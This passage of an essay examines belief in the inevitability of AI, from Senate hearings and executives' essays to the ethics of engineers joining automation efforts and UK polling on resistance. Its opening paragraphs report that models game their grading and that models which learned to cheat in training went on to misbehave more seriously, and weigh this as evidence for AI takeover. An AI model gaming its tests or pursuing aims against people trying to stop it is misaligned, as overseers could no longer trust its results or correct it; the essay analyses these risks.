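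The tests support Christiano's premise that models game their grading, but they are weaker evidence for a takeover. To take over, AI systems would have to pursue an aim for a long time while people tried to stop them, and cheating on a short task does not show that an agent can or would do this. An Anthropic study from August, as described by InternetUA, provides some evidence for a connection, since models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

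Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan took a different view the same month, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They also expect AI to improve quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously. But they think the speed at which people and organisations change will determine how soon AI affects society. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient to failures that nobody prevented.

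If they are right that adoption will be slow, people will have more time to resist gradual disempowerment, which can go only as fast as institutions hand over their work. If a hospital takes ten years to reorganise around AI, its staff have ten years to notice problems and object. Slow adoption protects less against the kind of failure Christiano fears, because AI agents can harm organisations that have not adopted them. OpenAI's agents, for example, could attack Hugging Face without being adopted there first. AI companies are also unlikely to adopt AI slowly, since they use their newest models in their own research before most hospitals adopt them.

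## What belief in inevitability does to choice and responsibility

Many people believe that they can't influence where technology is going. Even if this belief is false, it can affect what happens, because people who think they have no say in a decision seldom try to influence it. Some sociologists therefore criticise determinism as an ideology as well as a theory. They argue that it protects the people who make decisions about technology by hiding the fact that anyone is making them.

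The American historian Leo Marx, who edited *Does Technology Drive History?* with Smith, traced part of the problem to the word "technology". In a 2010 essay he pointed out that English speakers rarely used it in its present sense before 1900. They talked about machines, inventions and the "mechanic arts". The new word was useful for large systems such as the car industry, which includes engineers, shareholders, assembly lines and dealers as well as cars. But because the word covers so much, people can easily treat it as the name of a thing with powers of its own, a mistake critics also find in Ellul.

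When people say that "technology" is changing their lives, they don't have to say which company or ministry decided what. The Frailest Thing quotes Leo Marx's complaint that this way of thinking "relieves the citizenry of onerous decision-making obligations" and makes people feel politically powerless. His claim that "Technology, as such, makes nothing happen" goes too far, because lead pipes poison drinking water whoever owns them. But people chose to lay the pipes and other people can replace them, and Leo Marx was right that it is easy to leave these people out of the explanation.

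### Why the belief survives

By 2008 scholars had refuted technological determinism many times, but the public still believed it. The sociologist Sally Wyatt argued in *Technological determinism is dead; Long live technological determinism* (2008) that scholars could no longer just dismiss the belief as crude, because it helped to put technology beyond political control. The belief lasts partly because it fits everyday experience. Most people meet a new program only after somebody else has designed it and their employer or bank has started to require it. The program does come to them from outside, but they are wrong to conclude that nobody chose it.

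Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* finds a similar assumption in talk of "guardrails" for AI, which suggests that people can limit the damage AI does but can't decide what drives it. The metaphor is weak evidence of what people believe, though, because drivers still steer on roads with guardrails.

Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, explains how believing that technological change is inevitable could narrow democratic choice. Dotson calls this belief a "governing mentality", an unexamined set of assumptions that makes some options unthinkable. People who assume that whatever can be built should be built will think a government's job is to help citizens adapt. The belief then looks correct, because technology does come to govern society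 when nobody steers it.

Dotson's example is American farming in the mid-twentieth century, when powerful people used the new word "agribusiness" to present large industrial farms as the next natural stage of agriculture. Dotson argues that this helped to shift policy towards subsidies for corporations without much debate about the drawbacks, but claims only that it was one factor. The word was clearly convenient for people who wanted large farms, but it is harder to show that it changed the outcome, because tractors and cheap fertiliser would have favoured large farms whatever people called them.

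Citizens can end up in the same position without any belief in inevitability. Supporters of "permissionless innovation" think companies should be free to try new technologies by default, and that society can deal with any problems later. They accept that the consequences are uncertain, but they are betting that correction will still be practical once the harm is visible, which Collingridge doubted.

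### Inevitability in the debate about AI

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for such beliefs in six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted statements from 15 hours of testimony by theme. Many of the 21 witnesses came from technology companies. Three ideas kept coming up: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that it was inevitable, and that American companies had to lead its development to protect American values.

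William Dally of the chip-maker Nvidia said that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." Leach argues that senators took such ideas from the industry and that this kept them from considering ways to slow AI down. Leach also notes that witnesses called AI unstoppable while warning that heavy regulation could stall it. Both claims could be true if regulation would stall AI in America while other countries carried on.

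The hearings are good evidence that people in power talked this way, but weaker evidence of where they got the idea or how it affected them. Booker mentioned the genie at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have picked it up from Dally's testimony. Blumenthal had doubts about a pause but still wanted strict rules, and in September 2023 he and Josh Hawley proposed that an independent body license the most advanced models.

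Company leaders have made similar claims in writing. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compared two essays from the autumn of 2024, Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei's is about ten times as long and much more cautious in tone, but Barkett finds the same four moves in both:

- The writer keeps a distance from hype, and then makes sweeping predictions.
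- Artificial general intelligence appears as the next stage of human progress.
- The writer admits that there are risks, but the forecast stays the same.
- The future depends on companies like the writer's own, which the essay hardly mentions.

Altman's second move is to describe history in determinist terms, as a journey from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to an Intelligence Age. He sums up decades of research, investment and rivalry as "deep learning worked", so a reader could easily forget that people chose to fund it.

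Barkett sometimes finds more inevitability in the essays than they contain. Altman lists "human will" among the things the journey requires, though a hard determinist should consider it unnecessary. When Amodei writes about where humanity "was already headed", he means democracy and the rule of law, and he stops short of calling them inevitable. Two years later, Amodei called for AI development to slow down.

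In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) found that AI executives also differ widely in how far they treat technology as the best answer to social problems. Pérez-Urbina coded 14 of their texts from 2017 to 2025 sentence by sentence and scored each text for this view. Claims of inevitable progress were common, often next to promises of a utopian future, but the executives' positions moved further apart after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Neither Barkett nor Pérez-Urbina claims to know whether such texts persuade anyone.

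In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) argue that people who warn about AI and people who criticise the industry are determinists too. They compare one text from each of three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects superintelligent AI to wipe out humanity unless governments halt its development. The investor Marc Andreessen expects abundance, as long as nobody restrains markets and technology. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) expects AI to deepen existing injustices unless communities take control of research.

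The conditions attached to these forecasts weaken the comparison. Someone who says that a car will hit a wall unless the driver brakes assumes that the driver can brake. MIRI and DAIR describe what will happen if nobody acts because they want people to act, and a hard determinist would see no point in urging them to. The three texts do seem to share a narrower fault, since each recognises only one way to avoid the outcome it forecasts.

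### "It will happen anyway"

A belief in inevitability can also change what people think they are allowed to do. Barnett and colleagues write that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about. Their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs and "help accelerate the inevitable". An engineer with doubts about the project might reason like this:

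1. Somebody will build this technology whether or not I help.
2. So my help makes no difference to what happens.
3. It can't be wrong to do something that makes no difference.
4. So it isn't wrong for me to help.

The second step does not follow from the first. Even if a technology is certain to arrive, an engineer may affect when it arrives, who controls it and how safe it is.

Even if a technology is certain to arrive, the choice of when to launch it can affect whether thousands of people live or die. Suppose a technology will save 10,000 lives a year once launched, but there is a 10 per cent chance that its launch will cause an accident that kills a million people. A year of extra testing would cut that chance to 8 per cent, and a second year would cut it to 7.5 per cent. In the first year of delay, 10,000 people would die whom the technology would have saved, but the testing would prevent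 20,000 deaths on average, so the delay is worth it. In the second year, another 10,000 people would die, but the testing would prevent only 5,000 deaths on average, so the further delay isn't worth it.

Who builds the technology can matter just as much. If a careful company stands aside and a careless one launches the untested technology with a 15 per cent chance of an accident, the expected number of deaths rises by 50,000. This suggests a better argument for taking part, that somebody worse would otherwise do it. Founders of AI companies often make this argument. But it depends on facts about particular rivals, and a new competitor may make everyone else hurry. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, extra teams often increased the danger.

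The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar case in 1973. George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. If only consequences matter, George should probably accept. Williams thought this reasoning leaves out the special responsibility people have for their own actions. Anyone who agrees with him will also reject the third step of the engineer's argument.

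The third step also goes wrong when many people reason the same way. In an example by the philosopher Jonathan Glover, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No bandit makes any villager noticeably hungrier, but together they take everyone's lunch. Similarly, a thousand engineers could each say truthfully that a project would have gone ahead without them, even though it would have stopped if they had all refused to work on it.

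Barnett and colleagues accept that people may be able to delay a technology, and they don't rely on the claim that their work makes no difference. They want to speed up automation because they expect it to bring medical cures and great wealth. Others can dispute that claim about benefits, and Drago does, quoting Barnett's own estimate from earlier in 2025 of a roughly one-in-three chance that wages will fall below subsistence level within 20 years. Mechanize answers that people could live on investments, government support or charity. Even if that is right, it matters when automation arrives, because governments would need time to arrange the support.

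Drago also argues that people who truly believed their cause was inevitable wouldn't need to recruit or do anything else for it. He compares Mechanize to Karl Marx, who called the revolution a law of history but wrote a pamphlet to bring it about, and to John Calvin, who taught that God had already chosen whom to save but kept preaching.

The best reply to Drago's objection is that people can be certain of an outcome and still care when it comes. Karl Marx wrote in the preface to *Capital* that a society can't skip the stages of its development, but can "shorten and lessen the birth-pangs". Calvinists say that preaching is one of the means by which God saves people. Barnett and colleagues can similarly say that automation is inevitable but hiring engineers brings it sooner, so the objection works against fatalism but not against their view. However, if engineers who join can bring automation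 forward, engineers who refuse may be able to delay it, and both are partly responsible for when it comes.

Drago thinks individual choices matter especially in AI because good researchers are scarce. He reports that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars and had to raise the offer by about half before the researcher accepted. This shows how much a researcher is worth to one company in a race. The researcher's effect on when advanced AI arrives may be far smaller, since AI might have advanced just as fast if the researcher had joined a rival.

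Drago compares blaming incentives to saying "I was just following orders." If anything, an engineer who could easily find another job has a weaker excuse than a soldier.

### Why a convenient belief can still be true

Mechanize gains if engineers think automation is inevitable. Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, goes further and calls Mechanize's essay an example of how "smart people do evil things" and then find clever justifications. A motive doesn't make a belief false, though. A company that sells flood defences profits when people expect floods, but those people may still be right. Kulveit's other objection, that humanity may get better at coordinating, is more useful because it addresses the argument itself.

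Allan Dafoe observed in 2015 that "technological determinism" is mostly a label critics use to dismiss claims about technology's influence. Dotson also says that some academics use it as an insult, and Chandler, in *Technological or Media Determinism*, notes the same habit among sociologists. Using the label this way lets people reject a claim without checking whether it is true.

*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described "technodeterminist" to the Mechanize essay, calls determinism "obviously correct, at least as defined". One of its examples is that growing rice requires irrigation, which somebody has to fund and control. This is a reasonable point about how technology affects society, but a person can accept it and still think that people choose their technologies.

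Like Swer, Dotson doubts that strict determinism has had many serious defenders. If they are right, that may be another reason scholars' refutations of it have had so little effect on the public.

### When a prediction fulfils itself

Robert Merton, the sociologist who collected multiple discoveries, coined the term *self-fulfilling prophecy* in 1948. His example was a sound bank that fails because customers hear it is about to fail and withdraw their money. Predictions about technology can work similarly. Barkett cites research by Mads Borup and colleagues on how a promising forecast attracts the money, talent and legitimacy that make it more likely to come true. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a study of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, all of which presented AI as inevitable. Governments that invest because of such promises then need a return, which commits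 them further.

Belief can have this effect only if people's best choice depends on what they expect others to do. The two-country game shows how. In the version with a 10 per cent risk of an accident, a country gets 3 if both refrain, 2 if it develops the technology alone, −1 if both develop it and −2 if only its rival does. Let q be the probability it gives to its rival developing the technology:

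value of developing = 2(1 − q) − q = 2 − 3q

value of refraining = 3(1 − q) − 2q = 3 − 5q

A government does better by developing the technology if it puts the chance that its rival will do so, q, at more than one half. If experts convince both governments that the other will probably go ahead, both will, and the experts will seem to have been right. If each government puts the chance at 40 per cent, both will refrain. In the original version, with no accidents or inspections, each government does better by developing no matter what it expects its rival to do, so the prediction that both will develop is correct whether or not they believe it.

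A prediction is also more likely to be self-fulfilling if the person making it has power over the outcome. When Blumenthal said that a pause wasn't going to happen, he belonged to one of the few bodies that could have ordered one.

The same prediction can provoke resistance when people dislike the future it describes and think they can still prevent it. President Kennedy used his warning about the spread of nuclear weapons to argue for a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial ban later that year. How people respond probably depends largely on who they are. Investors can profit by acting early on a prediction that AI will replace workers, while the workers have good reason to resist being replaced.

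British surveys suggest that people can think AI is unavoidable and still resist it. *AI: the growing UK pushback* (Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues, 2026) reports on a poll of 2,055 adults in June 2026. According to *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (King's College London, 2026), 70 per cent thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI, but 42 per cent deliberately limited their use of it, so at least 12 per cent did both. The share who saw more risks than benefits had risen from 48 to 52 per cent since October 2023.

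Devlin (2026), in *Down with AI doom*, blames determinism for making AI's spread seem inevitable when it is a choice. Devlin thinks feeling powerless is making people resent the big technology companies, and points to copyright lawsuits and marches against data centres. The poll can't confirm that explanation. The most common reasons people gave for limiting their use of AI were worries about privacy and security (29 per cent) and a preference for working as they already did (22 per cent).

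Limiting one's own use of AI also has only a partial effect. One respondent whom Devlin quotes pointed out that people who give up AI will still be exposed to it. Someone who refuses to use a chatbot would still need a union, a lawsuit or a law to stop an employer from using AI to sort job applications. *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining* (2025) collects examples of groups as well as individuals who have defied the claim that AI is inevitable.

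Governments can provoke resistance by treating the growth of AI as something the public must adjust to. IPPR (2026), a British think tank, warned in April that the government risked a backlash by concentrating on faster AI growth without explaining how it would improve most people's lives. Euronews (2026) mentions new protest groups such as "QuitGPT" and reports that seven in ten of the more than 4,500 people in another King's College London survey worried about the economic effects of losing jobs to AI. In the same survey, according to ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*, two-thirds wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development. Those respondents evidently think that governments can still affect how fast AI develops.
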